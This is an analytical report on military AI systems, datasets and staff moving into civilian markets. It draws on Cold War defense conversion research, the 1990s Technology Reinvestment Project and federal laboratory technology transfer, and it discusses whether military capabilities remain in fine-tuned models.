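# What happens when military AI systems and teams move into civilian markets

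## Background: how military AI reaches civilian markets

Military AI is software that armed forces and their contractors train for military work, such as picking out vehicles in drone video, steering aircraft without a pilot or sorting intelligence reports. Some of it ends up with civilian customers. A company that built a navigation system for combat drones may sell a version to a mining firm. An engineer may leave an intelligence unit and found a security start-up, or a ministry may put labeled satellite images online for anyone to use. In each case, it matters what carries over from the military work and whether anyone is required to check it.

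### Terms

Defense conversion means putting the firms, equipment, research and people involved in military work to civilian use. *What Future Spillovers Will Defence Tech Create?*, an essay from the French business school HEC Paris, cites Rolls-Royce as a successful case. The company developed its engineering expertise by building engines for wartime aircraft. In 1945 it began work on the Avon jet engine, which entered military service and was then adapted for the de Havilland Comet, one of the first jet airliners.

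A spin-off is a technology developed for the military that later finds civilian buyers or users. GPS, for example, began as a military navigation and targeting system and is now built into smartphones. A spin-on is the reverse, a civilian technology that the military adopts. For example, in December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its three million staff access to commercial AI models (Bego, *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment...*, Chatham House, 2026).

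Dual-use means usable for both civilian and military purposes. The term first referred to nuclear materials that could be used in weapons or power plants, according to MIT's *Defining “Dual-Use”*. It now also names a category of goods under US export controls, the laws that require a government license to send listed goods, software or knowledge to foreign countries or persons. Bego applies the term broadly, to technologies ranging from ordinary cloud services to AI that guides drones onto targets, arguing that even targeting software could help an oil company monitor remote installations.

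A retained capability is an ability or piece of information that a system acquired for military use and that someone can still extract after the system is converted to civilian use. For example, a developer might retrain an image model that was trained to find armored vehicles so that it counts trucks for a highway agency. If a user can still get the model to find armored vehicles, it has a retained capability.

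Culture carry-over is the persistence of military habits, incentives and assumptions in a civilian firm or product. According to HEC Paris, young defense companies can develop very quickly because they can bypass certifications and security requirements that civilian buyers would insist on. A team that keeps working this way after taking on a hospital as a customer has carried its culture over. The product's users can also pick up habits. Longo (2026) argues in *Crisis Governance at the Joints* that when a drone operator's screen puts certain alerts first, that order gradually becomes the organization's template for how people should do the work.

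The point of conversion is the moment when a military system, dataset or model first serves a civilian purpose. That moment is easy to date for a tank factory but may not exist for AI. Longo's review comes out of STEADFAST, a Dutch project that develops drone swarms for soldiers and first responders at the same time. The project therefore has no later handover at which an inspector could step in. Longo concludes that developers have to design such systems from the start with limits on what they can be used for.

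### What a trained model is

An AI model of the current kind is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers in it, the model weights. Write it as f(x; w), where x is the input (a photograph, say), w stands for all the weights, and the result is a prediction, such as the probability that the photograph shows a truck. Developers start with weights that are more or less random. They run examples from the training data through the function and measure how far its predictions are from the right answers. That measure is the loss, L(w). Then they shift every weight slightly in the direction that makes the loss smaller:

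w ← w − η∇L(w)

The gradient ∇L(w) gives how the loss changes as each weight changes, and η sets the step size. Developers repeat this step many thousands of times. Afterwards, nobody needs the training data to run the model, because whatever the model learned from the data is now in w.

Fine-tuning uses the same procedure, but the developer starts with the finished weights of an existing model and continues training on a smaller set of data to change what the model does. Developers can use it to cheaply make a military variant of a general model or adapt a military model for civilian work. Fine-tuning may overwrite some of what the model learned before, but it is not guaranteed to. Unlearning is training meant to remove chosen knowledge or abilities that fine-tuning may leave in place.

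Converting a military AI model to civilian use differs from converting a tank factory because the model's weights are a file that can be copied. At two bytes each, 70 billion weights take up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Another copy costs almost nothing, whereas a second tank costs about as much as the first. A factory that switches to tractors stops making tanks, but a company can sell a civilian copy of a model while the military copy stays in use. If a copy leaks, its owner can't be sure of recovering every duplicate.

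A converted military model is also harder to inspect than a converted factory. A visitor to the factory can see whether the turret production line is still there, but a model's weights are billions of unlabeled numbers. Researchers can trace parts of what happens inside a model, but no one can yet use the weights to list everything it can do or which facts it absorbed. Testers therefore have to give the model tasks. If it fails one, the ability may be gone, or the tester may not have found the right way to ask.

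### The routes

The most visible route is a sale, in which a defense company offers its system to civilian buyers. In an essay, HEC Paris predicts this will happen with driverless ground vehicles. Armies are now driving their rapid development, and mining and construction companies, which are short of workers, could use them. The essay also covers Teletactica, a Ukrainian company that makes drone communication equipment that works under heavy jamming. Its co-founder lists disaster response and mountain rescue among the obvious next uses, but the company does not yet have a civilian business.

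A company can also fine-tune a copy of its general model for a defense ministry and later build a commercial product on that copy. The Pentagon's plan to train models on classified data would create such military variants. Outsiders might not be able to detect this reuse, since civilian customers see only a working product.

Military AI also reaches civilian developers through datasets, which an agency may release deliberately or lose in a leak. A dataset for training an image model consists of pictures and labels, and military analysts label what a commander needs to know about. A civilian developer who trains on their work adopts their categories, usually without having seen the reasons for them. Longo makes the general point that categories move between military and civilian use along with data and algorithms.

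Finally, military AI expertise reaches civilian markets when people leave the military. Israel's cybersecurity industry grew in good part out of Unit 8200, a military intelligence unit. According to HEC Paris, the founders of the strongest of these companies brought intuition from the unit but rebuilt their products almost entirely from scratch for civilian customers in regulated industries. They carried over know-how rather than the military product, which is nearly the opposite of what happens when someone copies a model's weights. Bego links Israel's success in AI (seventh in the world on one index, for a country that ranks 97th in population) partly to the large number of tech workers who served in the army. The ranking is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it, since Israel differs from other small countries in many other ways.

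### How much money is involved

There is no single figure for investment in military AI, because the totals depend on which companies are counted. *Defense tech startups had their best funding year ever in 2025* (Ruitenberg, 2026) reports 2025 totals from two data firms. PitchBook counted $49.1 billion in venture capital deals, and CB Insights counted $17.9 billion in equity funding. Both totals include dual-use companies, PitchBook's includes firms whose main market is civilian, and neither separates AI from the rest of defense technology. Both rose from 2024, when PitchBook counted $27.2 billion and CB Insights counted $7.3 billion.

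Venture investment in defense technology kept rising in 2026. Garfinkle's *Defense tech VC hit a record $37.9 billion last quarter* (2026) reports a quarterly total close to PitchBook's figure for all of 2025, though the two may not count the same companies. In Europe, defense technology now receives 11.1 percent of all venture capital, according to Tech.eu's *European defencetech hits record $7.4B as investment nearly triples in 2026* (2026).

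Public budgets are also hard to add up. The Pentagon first gave autonomous systems their own category in its fiscal 2026 budget request, at $13.4 billion, as reported in Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems*. That money was spread across 348 budget lines, according to Sherman (2025) in *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request*. For fiscal 2027, the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, requested $102.5 billion for AI and autonomy in its *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026). Of this, $53.6 billion was for drones and defenses against drones, and $46 billion was for computing infrastructure to run AI.

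Congress has not granted that money and probably won't grant most of it. The whole $102.5 billion depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group is the office with the most at stake. *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (Breaking Defense, 2026) reports that the group had $225.9 million in fiscal 2026 and that the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for it, all but $1 billion through reconciliation. *Coons: Congress 'Out Of Time' To Do Reconciliation* (Beinart, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Senator Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defense appropriations subcommittee, said Congress was out of time for such a bill.

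The Senate's draft provides far less, with $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, including an additional $3 billion for the group, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. Even so, that $3 billion is thirteen times what the group had the year before. The bill was still a committee draft in mid-November.

### The Cold War comparison

The best-documented earlier case is the end of the Cold War. US defense procurement, the buying of weapons and equipment, fell by about 60 percent in real terms in the decade to 1997-98. Companies that had depended on Pentagon orders had to find civilian customers, merge with a rival or shrink. The federal government paid for programs to help them convert and to move technology out of the weapons laboratories. Researchers studied what happened when these military teams tried to sell to civilians.

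The main reason to doubt that this record applies to AI is that most AI now moves the other way, from civilian firms to the military. Bego cites an estimate of $53 billion in Pentagon contracts with large technology companies between 2018 and 2022. In 2025 Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI signed deals to bring models they had built for the general market into the US military. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President's FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War*, the fiscal 2027 request includes $6.8 billion to integrate AI, some of it bought commercially, into military platforms and workflows.

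Spending is also rising. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* describes the Senate draft's total as the largest annual discretionary sum for defense in US history, adjusted for inflation. A drone start-up in 2026 does not face the falling orders that led a radar maker in 1993 to look for civilian customers.

This is right about the main direction in which technology moves, and it means that findings about struggling firms may not apply to firms with plenty of money. But technology that enters the military can also return to civilian markets. Computer graphics has moved in both directions. HEC Paris traces it from a Pentagon-funded center at the University of Utah in 1965, through companies such as Pixar and Adobe, and back to the armed forces, which now buy commercial graphics software for battlefield simulations.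 A general model that a company fine-tunes for a ministry could move into military use and back much faster, because a copy costs so little. Defense start-ups often plan for civilian sales from the beginning, and trained staff change jobs in good years as well as bad ones.

A conversion can also happen without a budget cut. A dispute with the Pentagon can be enough. In March 2026, the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over the use of its models. Venture funding can also fall while military budgets hold steady. Two investors who spoke to Garfinkle compared the current boom to 2021 and warned of "tourist money." If they are right, many defense start-ups will be looking for civilian customers within a few years.

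This reply is better supported for people, where it rests on decades of Israeli experience, than for models, where it rests mostly on forecasts. Bego calls the paper's own projections speculative. The HEC Paris essay has two writers, one of whom works for the European Defense Tech Hub and so has a professional interest in defense start-ups succeeding in civilian markets.

### Kinds of evidence

There is little direct evidence about converted military AI, so much of the evidence has to come from research on related subjects. Surveys of defense firms and reviews of government programs from the 1990s help show whether companies managed to sell to civilians and what got in their way. Statistical studies of the weapons laboratories cover many cases at once, including cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs), the contracts under which a federal laboratory does joint research with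 an outside partner. These studies can show how much technology leaves the laboratories and under what conditions, but harm is harder to count than patents and licenses. Studies that track people after they leave military work can establish where they go and what they do there.

The evidence on datasets comes from case reports, which can prove that something has happened but not how often it happens. Controlled experiments can test whether a model keeps an ability after retraining, because researchers know what went into the model and can test what is left, but they usually use models smaller than the ones companies sell. Observing military systems in use by police forces, agencies and companies provides the most realistic evidence, but it rarely separates the effect of a system's military origin from the effects of the buyer's own characteristics. Determining who has a duty to check a converted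 system requires legal analysis of both export controls and civilian rules such as the EU AI Act.

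## Surveys and programme reviews: defense firms in the 1990s

In the early 1990s, most American writers on the defense industry thought its companies were badly suited to civilian markets. Murray Weidenbaum, who had chaired President Reagan's Council of Economic Advisers, wrote that military and civilian decision making were "almost worlds apart." Seymour Melman and Jacques Gansler also treated the two as largely separate systems, and Ann Markusen and Joel Yudken described a "wall of separation" between them. Even John Alic and colleagues, who wanted companies to make military and civilian goods together, wrote that defense divisions often had their own workforces, accounting practices and corporate culture. In *Are Defense and Non-Defense Manufacturing Practices All That Different?*, Kelley and Watkins (1998) collected these statements to test them. They could find no rigorous comparison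 of defense and civilian plants since 1962.

If the argument is right, a company that has served the Pentagon for decades will carry its culture over when it tries to sell buses or ovens, and civilian customers won't put up with its habits.

### Why observers expected defense companies to fail

The Office of Technology Assessment, which then advised Congress, listed the barriers to conversion in *Defense Companies* (1992). Several come from having a single customer. A prime contractor, the company that holds the main contract for a weapon, deals with very few buyers and needs no distribution network, so it never learns to run one. Raytheon, for example, developed a microwave oven from its radar work but sold it mostly to hospitals and restaurants. It made no serious effort to get the price down to what a household could afford until after it bought the appliance maker Amana in 1965. "We knew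 almost nothing about commercial marketing," one executive said.

Defense companies also earned their profits differently. Under a cost-plus contract, the government pays the company's approved costs plus a fee. Even when the two sides agree on a fixed price, officials may base it on what earlier units cost. Suppose a part costs $100 to make and the government allows a 10 percent profit, or $10. If the company buys a machine that cuts the cost to $80, the next price drops to $88 and the profit to $8. A civilian manufacturer that can still charge the market price of $110 would keep the $20 it saved.

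A 1976 Pentagon review found a pattern consistent with this reasoning: defense contractors had only 42 percent as much plant and machinery per dollar of sales as makers of durable goods in general. That isn't conclusive, since a company that builds a few dozen aircraft a year has less use for expensive machinery anyway.

Military specifications were another barrier, because they often covered how a company had to make a product as well as what the product had to do. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, rigid specifications blocked progress in military uses of fast-moving technologies such as fiber optics. Kelley and Watkins found another example at Delroyd, a maker of industrial gears. When the Navy ordered replacement gears for older ships, it generally asked for the original materials, so it could pay more for gears that were worse than those Delroyd sold to other customers.

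The Pentagon had more than 25,000 auditors, investigators and inspectors, and its contractors employed tens of thousands of people to respond to them. The contractors included this cost in their prices. Civilian customers would not pay for it, which is probably a leading reason why most companies that did both military and civilian work kept the two apart. Rockwell Collins, a leading maker of aircraft electronics, shared research between its military and commercial sides but separated nearly everything else.

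Finally, the government controlled what a company could do with its own inventions. A weapon maker could not sell to another buyer without the Pentagon's permission, and the Pentagon prohibited civilian sales of some components altogether. If a civilian sale was legal, the company might have to repay part of the development cost if the product contained as little as 10 percent of the original military system. The Pentagon could also claim the right to pass a company's technical data to rival firms bidding for later orders. Some companies therefore kept their best commercial technology out of military projects.

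### The conversions of the 1970s

Much of the industry's pessimism came from a few large companies that had tried to convert around the end of the Vietnam War. Boeing's helicopter division, Vertol, was losing military orders when it won a contract in 1973 to build trolley cars for Boston and San Francisco. It agreed to a schedule that left no time to test the new design properly in operation. The first cars entered service in Boston in January 1977, and within weeks they had problems with their brakes and other major components. Boeing made more than 65 design changes in the first year and lost tens of millions of dollars on the contract.

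Grumman, the maker of the F-14 fighter, had a similar experience with buses. In 1978 it bought the bus company Flxible, which had already designed a new model. Grumman claimed the model was the most thoroughly tested bus Flxible had produced. The tests followed aerospace practice and included a computer analysis, testing to destruction under extreme conditions and a drive on a "torture track," but nobody had run the bus for long on ordinary city streets with potholes. In New York, a frame over the rear axle snapped, inspectors found that other parts of the chassis were likely to crack, and Grumman had to refit about 2,900 buses.

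Other ventures worked technically but made little money. Allied Signal dominated the North American market for electronic transit controls for much of 15 years but barely broke even. Its officials said the aerospace habit of putting performance ahead of cost had "infected" the transit business. General Electric tried to sell a remote-controlled arm for undersea oil work, which it had developed for the Navy and which let the operator feel resistance. Exxon found the arm more sophisticated than it needed. GE sold the technology to a small submarine company, which built a simpler, cheaper version that succeeded.

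These cases are only weak evidence for the culture thesis. Boeing eventually fixed its trolley cars, and the later ones ran reliably in San Francisco and Chicago for years. It left the business partly because the federal government had given up on a national standard for transit cars, which would have allowed longer production runs, and partly because defense spending was rising again. Pullman, Budd and General Motors were experienced civilian companies with no defense culture to overcome in this market, and they also stopped making transit vehicles. The market itself therefore probably explains a good deal of the defense firms' failures.

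Defense companies reported more success in commercial markets than their famous failures would suggest. In a 1991 survey of executives at 125 defense companies, half had attempted a commercial venture in the previous five years, and half of those reported a success. But the executives were judging their own ventures, which apparently included purchases of existing civilian companies. A successful purchase shows that a defense company can own a civilian business, but it is little evidence of whether the company can convert its own operations to civilian work.

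### The machining survey

In 1991 Kelley and Watkins surveyed 1,124 American plants, of which 973 were still manufacturing and did precision machining, the cutting and shaping of metal with machine tools. The plants came from 21 industries that rely heavily on machining, including aircraft, missiles, engines, cars and farm machinery. Kelley and Harvey Brooks had first surveyed this sample in 1986-87. It contained equal numbers of plants from five size classes so that there would be enough large plants to study, and the researchers weighted the answers to represent the whole population. The response rate was 91 percent, which is very high for a business survey.

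An estimated 48.8 percent of plants in these industries (plus or minus 3.1 points), or nearly 40,000 plants, did defense work. Almost two-thirds of them sold nothing directly to the Pentagon and only supplied other contractors.

In 1990, 80.4 percent of defense plants sold more than half of their output to commercial customers while making military products in the same facility. At the median defense plant, military work was 15 percent of sales. These figures are evidence against a wall of separation between military and commercial production, which should have made most of these plants specialized military producers.

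Kelley and Watkins visited several plants to see whether they kept military work separate from commercial work. Electroid, a New Jersey company, made brakes and clutches for photocopiers, packaging machines, the Apache helicopter and the turret of the M1 tank. A worker there might spend an hour on a part for an aerospace or military customer and the next hour on one for industrial machinery. The visible difference was that parts for nuclear, aerospace and military customers traveled in blue bins and everything else in tan ones, to remind workers that the blue-bin jobs came with detailed written instructions.

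The defense plants were also better equipped, contrary to the pricing argument. Sixty-six percent had computer-controlled machine tools, compared with 50 percent of plants with no defense work. They cooperated more with outsiders as well. Kelley and Watkins compared prime contractors and subcontractors separately with civilian plants on 43 measures of cooperation, such as lending equipment or training a supplier's staff. Each group of defense plants scored higher on 19 of the 43 measures, while the civilian plants scored higher in only four of the 86 comparisons.

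Kelley and Watkins give part of the credit to the Pentagon, which spent $150 million to $200 million a year in the 1980s on a program to improve manufacturing technology. Their data can't rule out that better-run plants were more likely to win defense orders. In an earlier version of the study, described in MIT News' *Study finds defense contractors adjust readily to changes*, they also suggested that so much overlap between military and civilian production might reflect the weakness of America's commercial producers as much as the strength of its defense contractors.

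The survey's biggest limitation for AI is that it covered machining and so excluded electronics, computers and communications equipment, the industries closest to AI. Kelley and Watkins declined to speculate about those industries, noting that their technology changed unusually fast. The sample came from a 1984 directory, so it also excluded start-ups founded later.

The survey is also limited as evidence about conversion. A gear maker that sells 90 percent of its output to civilian customers and 10 percent to the Navy was a civilian company all along, so it has not converted anything. The survey shows that military work didn't make such plants unfit for civilian markets, but not that a company could take a product designed for soldiers and find civilian buyers for it.

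### How both views can hold

The two sides were mostly looking at different companies. The pessimists wrote about the largest contractors. The top 100 received about 60 percent of the money in prime contracts, but they spent much of it on suppliers. Managers at the Fort Worth plant that assembled the F-16 fighter estimated that subcontracts accounted for more than 70 percent of the aircraft's cost. The plant was a specialized military facility, but the companies that made the aircraft's parts included thousands of ordinary machine shops.

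The survey shows traces of this division. Among plants belonging to larger companies, 22.3 percent of prime contractors depended on defense for at least half of their sales, against 12.1 percent of subcontractors. Highly specialized plants, those with at least 80 percent of their output going to defense, produced just under a third of the value of military goods in these industries, which is more than their number would suggest.

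Even among the top contractors, separating military from commercial work was partly a choice. GE Aircraft Engines ran the two together in everything except marketing and still met the Pentagon's rules. Hughes Aircraft built military and commercial satellites with the same engineers, whom a former chief executive called "entirely interchangeable among projects." These companies had the same customer and the same auditors as their more specialized rivals, but they also had a civilian product close to the military one. A jet engine for a tanker aircraft is nearly the same as one for an airliner, while a missile submarine has no civilian version.

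The barriers seem to depend more on what a company makes than on whether it does defense work. A company with a general-purpose process or component can serve both military and civilian markets without much trouble. One that assembles complete systems for a single buyer has to find a new product and new customers, and often has to learn to control costs at the same time.

### Diversify or merge

*Defense Conversion*, a 1996 opinion article in the Christian Science Monitor based on three years of research, contrasts two ways large contractors responded to the cuts of the 1990s. Rockwell, Hughes and TRW invested their own earnings in moving aerospace and communications technology into civilian products, and each brought military work below 40 percent of its sales. Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, Loral, Litton and McDonnell Douglas used their cash to buy competitors, and each remained more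 than 70 percent dependent on defense.

TRW is an example of the first strategy. It sold the New York Stock Exchange a computer system to control access to its building and trading floor, and embassies and airports were possible next customers. Westinghouse, which made military sensors, moved into air traffic control and home security. These companies started with what they knew, often selling to another government agency, and few wanted to repeat Boeing's move into trolley cars.

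A falling military share is a poor measure of conversion, though. Take a company with $60 million in military sales and $40 million in civilian sales. If its military sales drop to $26 million and its civilian sales don't change, the military share still falls from 60 percent to 39 percent. A company can also lower the share by selling its defense division. The article criticizes investment bankers for pushing TRW and Rockwell to do this. To tell whether a company has converted, one needs to know whether its civilian sales grew and whether former military staff or technology contributed to that growth.

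Mergers could also stop conversions already under way. Northrop's takeover of Grumman ended Grumman's efforts on Long Island, and Loral's purchase of the Los Angeles company Librascope sidelined the work there. Managers were busy combining large organizations and paying off debt. The Pentagon made mergers cheaper by letting companies charge some of the costs, including plant closings and severance pay, to current defense contracts. It offered no comparable help to a defense company that wanted to buy a civilian partner.

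According to The Christian Science Monitor, firms of all sizes needed "two, three, five, or even seven years" to change direction, and those with committed managers and enough money to get through the transition often succeeded. The range is useful, but the article argues against mergers and doesn't explain how the researchers decided when a change was complete. The range also presumably excludes companies that gave up early.

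### The Technology Reinvestment Project

The federal government's largest attempt to connect defense and civilian industry was the Technology Reinvestment Project, which ran from 1993 to 1997. The Pentagon's advanced research agency, known at different times as ARPA and DARPA, managed it. President Clinton presented it as a conversion program and nicknamed it "Operation Restore Jobs." But the officials who designed it wanted dual-use technologies that would reach the armed forces faster and more cheaply because civilian customers were buying them too.

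The project was designed on the assumption that the culture thesis was true. According to *The Dual-Use Dilemma* (Stowsky 1997), most of the project's officials believed that a traditional contractor with high overheads and cost-plus habits would probably fail in commercial markets on its own. They therefore required companies to apply in teams that combined defense firms with commercial firms, universities or national laboratories. The commercial partner was supposed to teach the defense partner about marketing and low-cost manufacturing. For example, Aerojet, a defense contractor, worked with General Motors and Boeing on aerogels, which are extremely good insulators.

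Applicants had to pay at least half of the cost and give evidence that the technology could survive commercially within five years without more federal money. The cost sharing was meant to give companies a reason to drop an approach that wasn't working. Schmidt (1993), in *The Technology Reinvestment Project*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office, found that some teams could get around this requirement by counting money from other federal programs toward their half. This may not have mattered much in practice. According to Stowsky, each dollar from the project attracted an average of $1.33 in nonfederal money, so the project supplied about 43 percent of the combined sum.

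Published figures for the project's cost differ. Schmidt gives about $480 million for fiscal 1993 alone. The Potomac Institute for Policy Studies' *Dual Use Research Project Report* (1996) lists $846 million for developing technology, $233 million for spreading existing technology to companies and $60 million for manufacturing education, a total of $1.14 billion. SSTI's *TRP Review Finds Benefits* puts the awards at nearly $1 billion. Individual awards ranged from $130,000 to $80 million and averaged about $5.8 million, too little to rescue a large contractor.

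The most complete evidence on results is a later Potomac Institute review, summarized by SSTI, that covered 112 of the 133 technology development projects. A third of them had already put something on the commercial market, and the reviewers expected another 61 percent to do so soon. A third had moved into military service, compared with an estimated 18 percent for traditional military research.

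If these figures are right, the project did well on both aims. A one-third commercial success rate within a few years is respectable for early-stage technology. But DARPA paid for the review of its own program, and the 61 percent is a forecast. The comparison with traditional research rests on an estimate. It is also unfair, because the project chose its teams by competition and required them to invest their own money, so it probably attracted technologies that were closer to market.

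It is also unclear how much of this would have happened anyway. Many recipients told Stowsky or others that the grant had only sped up an investment they were already planning, but most of the teams the Potomac Institute's panel studied said they would not have undertaken their projects, at least on the same scale, without the government. Both accounts rely on recipients' statements about their own intentions, and a company hoping for another grant has a reason to say the last one was essential.

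A small project at Hi-Shear Technology shows how hard it is to define success. The company, which made explosive devices for spacecraft and weapons, received money to adapt them into tools for freeing people trapped in crashed cars, partly to keep its explosives experts in work. Cooper (1995), in *Technology Reinvestment Project*, testimony for the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reports that the company then decided to stop using explosives in one of the tools. It ended up selling two metal cutters to fire departments. The project worked as a business venture but partly failed to preserve a military skill, and the research agency cut its funding by $254,000.

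### The pull toward military needs

Stowsky, who had worked on technology policy as an economist on President Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers, thought that a program like this would always drift back toward the military. He argued that because the funds came out of the defense budget, officials had to justify every project to Congress by its value for defense. The easiest justification was the "but for" test, which asks whether industry would have made the investment without federal money. If so, the grant looks like a waste.

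Industry will usually pay for the features that civilian customers want, but not for those that only soldiers need. A manager who has to pass the "but for" test is therefore under pressure to choose projects with more military-only features, which make the resulting product less attractive to civilians. Once a factory makes something that the Pentagon can't get anywhere else, officials also have a strong reason to keep the factory going.

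Stowsky had precedents for this from the 1980s, when the Pentagon funded dual-use research through a program for very fast computer chips and through the Strategic Computing Program, which included much of the Pentagon's AI research. Both programs had some success in adapting commercial technology for military use but drifted toward products that served only the military. Some manufacturers built separate production lines for the military versions.

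The clearest case from the 1990s was the effort to build an American flat-panel display industry, partly through the Technology Reinvestment Project. Japanese companies dominated the civilian market. The American displays had to work in desert and Arctic temperatures, be readable in direct sunlight and come in nonstandard sizes, none of which laptop makers needed. Stowsky feared that civilian companies would keep buying from Japan while the Pentagon supported a small industry of its own, the outcome the program was meant to prevent.

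Congress added to the pressure in September 1994 by making the military services full participants in choosing research areas and evaluating proposals. The following April it required that service representatives form a majority on the selection panels and demanded a report on the military need behind each new award. The research agency stopped accepting proposals for education and for spreading existing technology. After fiscal 1996, the Pentagon closed the project to new work and replaced it with smaller programs more clearly aimed at military needs. Critics such as Senator Ted Stevens had called it a waste of defense money on nondefense projects, according to Laser Focus World's *Dual-use technology is still big business* (1997).

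There is therefore strong evidence that politics pulled the rules toward the military, but weaker evidence that it spoiled the projects. Cooper's office examined 11 randomly chosen projects from the first two rounds and judged that six served a military need directly and five only indirectly, so the early portfolio was fairly mixed. Stowsky also acknowledged that most projects had so far kept to their dual-use aims, and the later review found equal shares reaching commercial and military users.

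The Potomac Institute's panel, which included four retired generals and admirals, did not regard the pull as a problem. It concluded that military needs "must dictate program choices." In its view, the purpose of dual-use research was to get better and cheaper equipment for the armed forces, and civilian sales were a means to that end. This is a disagreement about goals more than facts. Stowsky himself concluded that civilian spin-offs would never be more than by-products of a program with a military purpose, and the panel would have had little reason to object.

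### Russian conversion

The Soviet Union and then Russia attempted conversion on a much larger scale. Mikhail Gorbachev announced a conversion plan at the United Nations in December 1988. Soviet defense enterprises already made many civilian goods, including nearly all of the country's televisions and most of its refrigerators. Planners told them to make more and assigned weapons plants new products such as food-processing machinery. The enterprises had engineers and equipment but little say in what to produce and no experience of competing for customers.

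In 1992 the new Russian government cut weapons purchases by about two-thirds. It freed most prices at the same time, and inflation wiped out household savings. Russians who could still afford a television often preferred an imported one. Civilian production at defense plants, which was supposed to replace the lost military orders, then fell too. Many plants kept their workers but cut their hours or left their wages unpaid, and some of the best-known aircraft makers survived by exporting fighters to China and India.

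This case complicates the optimistic reading of the American machining survey. Soviet enterprises had made military and civilian goods in the same plants for decades, but this didn't save them when they lost their guaranteed buyers. The Russian economy was collapsing at the time, so the case can't show what conversion would have achieved in better conditions. It still suggests that shared production is not enough without customers who can freely choose the product and pay for it.

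### Which findings could apply to an AI company

Some of this record concerns physical manufacturing and doesn't apply to AI companies. They have no assembly lines to retool, and software has no close equivalent to the difference between building one bomber a month and building a dozen airliners. The figures on computer-controlled machine tools aren't relevant either. It is less clear whether the two to seven years that defense firms needed would apply to AI companies. Retraining a model can take days, but part of the delay in the 1990s came from finding customers and learning what they wanted, and software doesn't obviously make that faster.

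The lesson from Grumman's buses applies well to military AI because it concerns testing. Grumman's engineers tested for extreme conditions and missed the ordinary ones. A company that has proved its navigation software under jamming and enemy fire could make the same mistake on a building site, where the hazards are parked vans and people carrying ladders. Allied Signal's difficulty with costs may also recur. A model designed for a customer who will pay almost any price for the best performance could be too expensive for civilian customers to run.

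The findings about audits and specifications may apply in reverse to today's defense start-ups. Contractors in the 1990s brought too much paperwork into civilian markets. Many of these newer firms grew up outside that system and, as HEC Paris notes, can skip certifications, so they would bring too little. Both are culture carry-over, but a buyer who has read only the older literature would look for excess paperwork rather than missing certifications.

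Contract terms matter for both generations. If a defense ministry pays to fine-tune a model, the contract may determine whether the company can sell the result to civilians and whether the ministry can give it to a competitor. Stowsky's argument about funding also applies to companies without factories. A company that depends on a ministry's orders will tend to improve whatever the ministry is paying for, even if it told its investors that the civilian version would come next. This tendency should be weaker for a large AI developer with millions of civilian users than for a drone start-up with one big customer.

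The machining survey's finding that military and civilian work could share equipment without difficulty needs the most care when applied to AI. A lathe retains nothing from cutting a tank turret part when it later cuts a photocopier part, but a model trained on military data retains something from that data in its weights. If an AI company uses one model for both kinds of customer, the sharing that made Electroid efficient could also let capabilities retained from military training reach civilian users. Sorting the work into different-colored bins, which can keep machined parts separate, would not prevent this.

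## Statistical studies: technology transfer from defense laboratories

Most of the evidence on defense companies comes from surveys and individual cases. The evidence on the government's weapons laboratories is more systematic, because federal agencies counted their patents, licenses and research agreements. The Energy Department owns the nuclear weapons laboratories Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia, but contractors run them. The University of California ran Livermore from its founding in 1952. When the Cold War ended, these laboratories had less weapons work to do, and Congress wanted them to help American industry.

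### The laws

For decades, officials disagreed about who should own inventions that taxpayers had paid for. A wartime commission argued in 1945 that companies would not invest in a government patent if their rivals could use it too. Two years later, the Justice Department objected that private ownership would let a company charge the public for technology the public had already financed. *Reinventing public R&D* (Jaffe and Lerner, 2001) describes how federal policy went back and forth between these views for the next thirty years.

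Two laws passed in 1980 moved policy toward private ownership. The Stevenson-Wydler Technology Innovation Act made technology transfer a goal of every federal laboratory and required the major ones to set up an office for it. The Bayh-Dole Act let universities and nonprofit organizations keep the patents on government-funded research. It also let laboratories run by government employees grant exclusive licenses, so a company could invest in an invention knowing that no competitor would get the same rights.

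The Federal Technology Transfer Act of 1986 created the cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), but only for government-run laboratories. Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia could not sign one until the National Competitiveness Technology Transfer Act of 1989 extended the power to contractor-run laboratories.

Under one of these joint research contracts, the laboratory can cover its own costs but, unlike the Technology Reinvestment Project, can't give the company money. The company can receive the rights to any intellectual property produced by the joint work. The government keeps a nonexclusive license, which lets it use the intellectual property but not control who else uses it.

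If a weapons laboratory and a company developed an image-recognition program on these terms, the company could sell it to hospitals while the government used it to find targets. The agreement would settle who owned the program, but not whether the hospital version could still find targets.

### Rise and fall

The number of active cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs) grew about a hundredfold in nine years and then fell, according to federal figures that the economist David Mowery reviewed for a National Science Foundation workshop.

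| Year | Defense Department | Energy Department | All agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 3 | none | 34 |
| 1990 | 113 | 1 | 460 |
| 1992 | 277 | 250 | 1,078 |
| 1994 | 563 | 1,094 | 2,471 |
| 1996 | 1,086 | 1,677 | 3,688 |
| 1998 | 1,424 | 868 | 3,201 |

The Energy Department accounts for the whole decline in agreements. Its total fell by 809 between 1996 and 1998, while the other agencies' combined total rose by 322. Its spending on its share of the work fell even faster, from $346 million in fiscal 1995 to an estimated $94 million in 1999 (Mowery, *Using Cooperative Research and Development Agreements as S&T Indicators*).

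Cohen and Noll (1995), in *Privatizing Public Research*, predicted political trouble for CRADAs while the program was still growing. President Clinton was then proposing to devote 10 to 20 percent of the Energy Department's laboratory budget to them. National security had given federal research broad support during the Cold War, and Cohen and Noll doubted that helping companies compete with foreign rivals could do the same. They expected failed projects to look like waste and successful ones to anger the companies that lost business to them.

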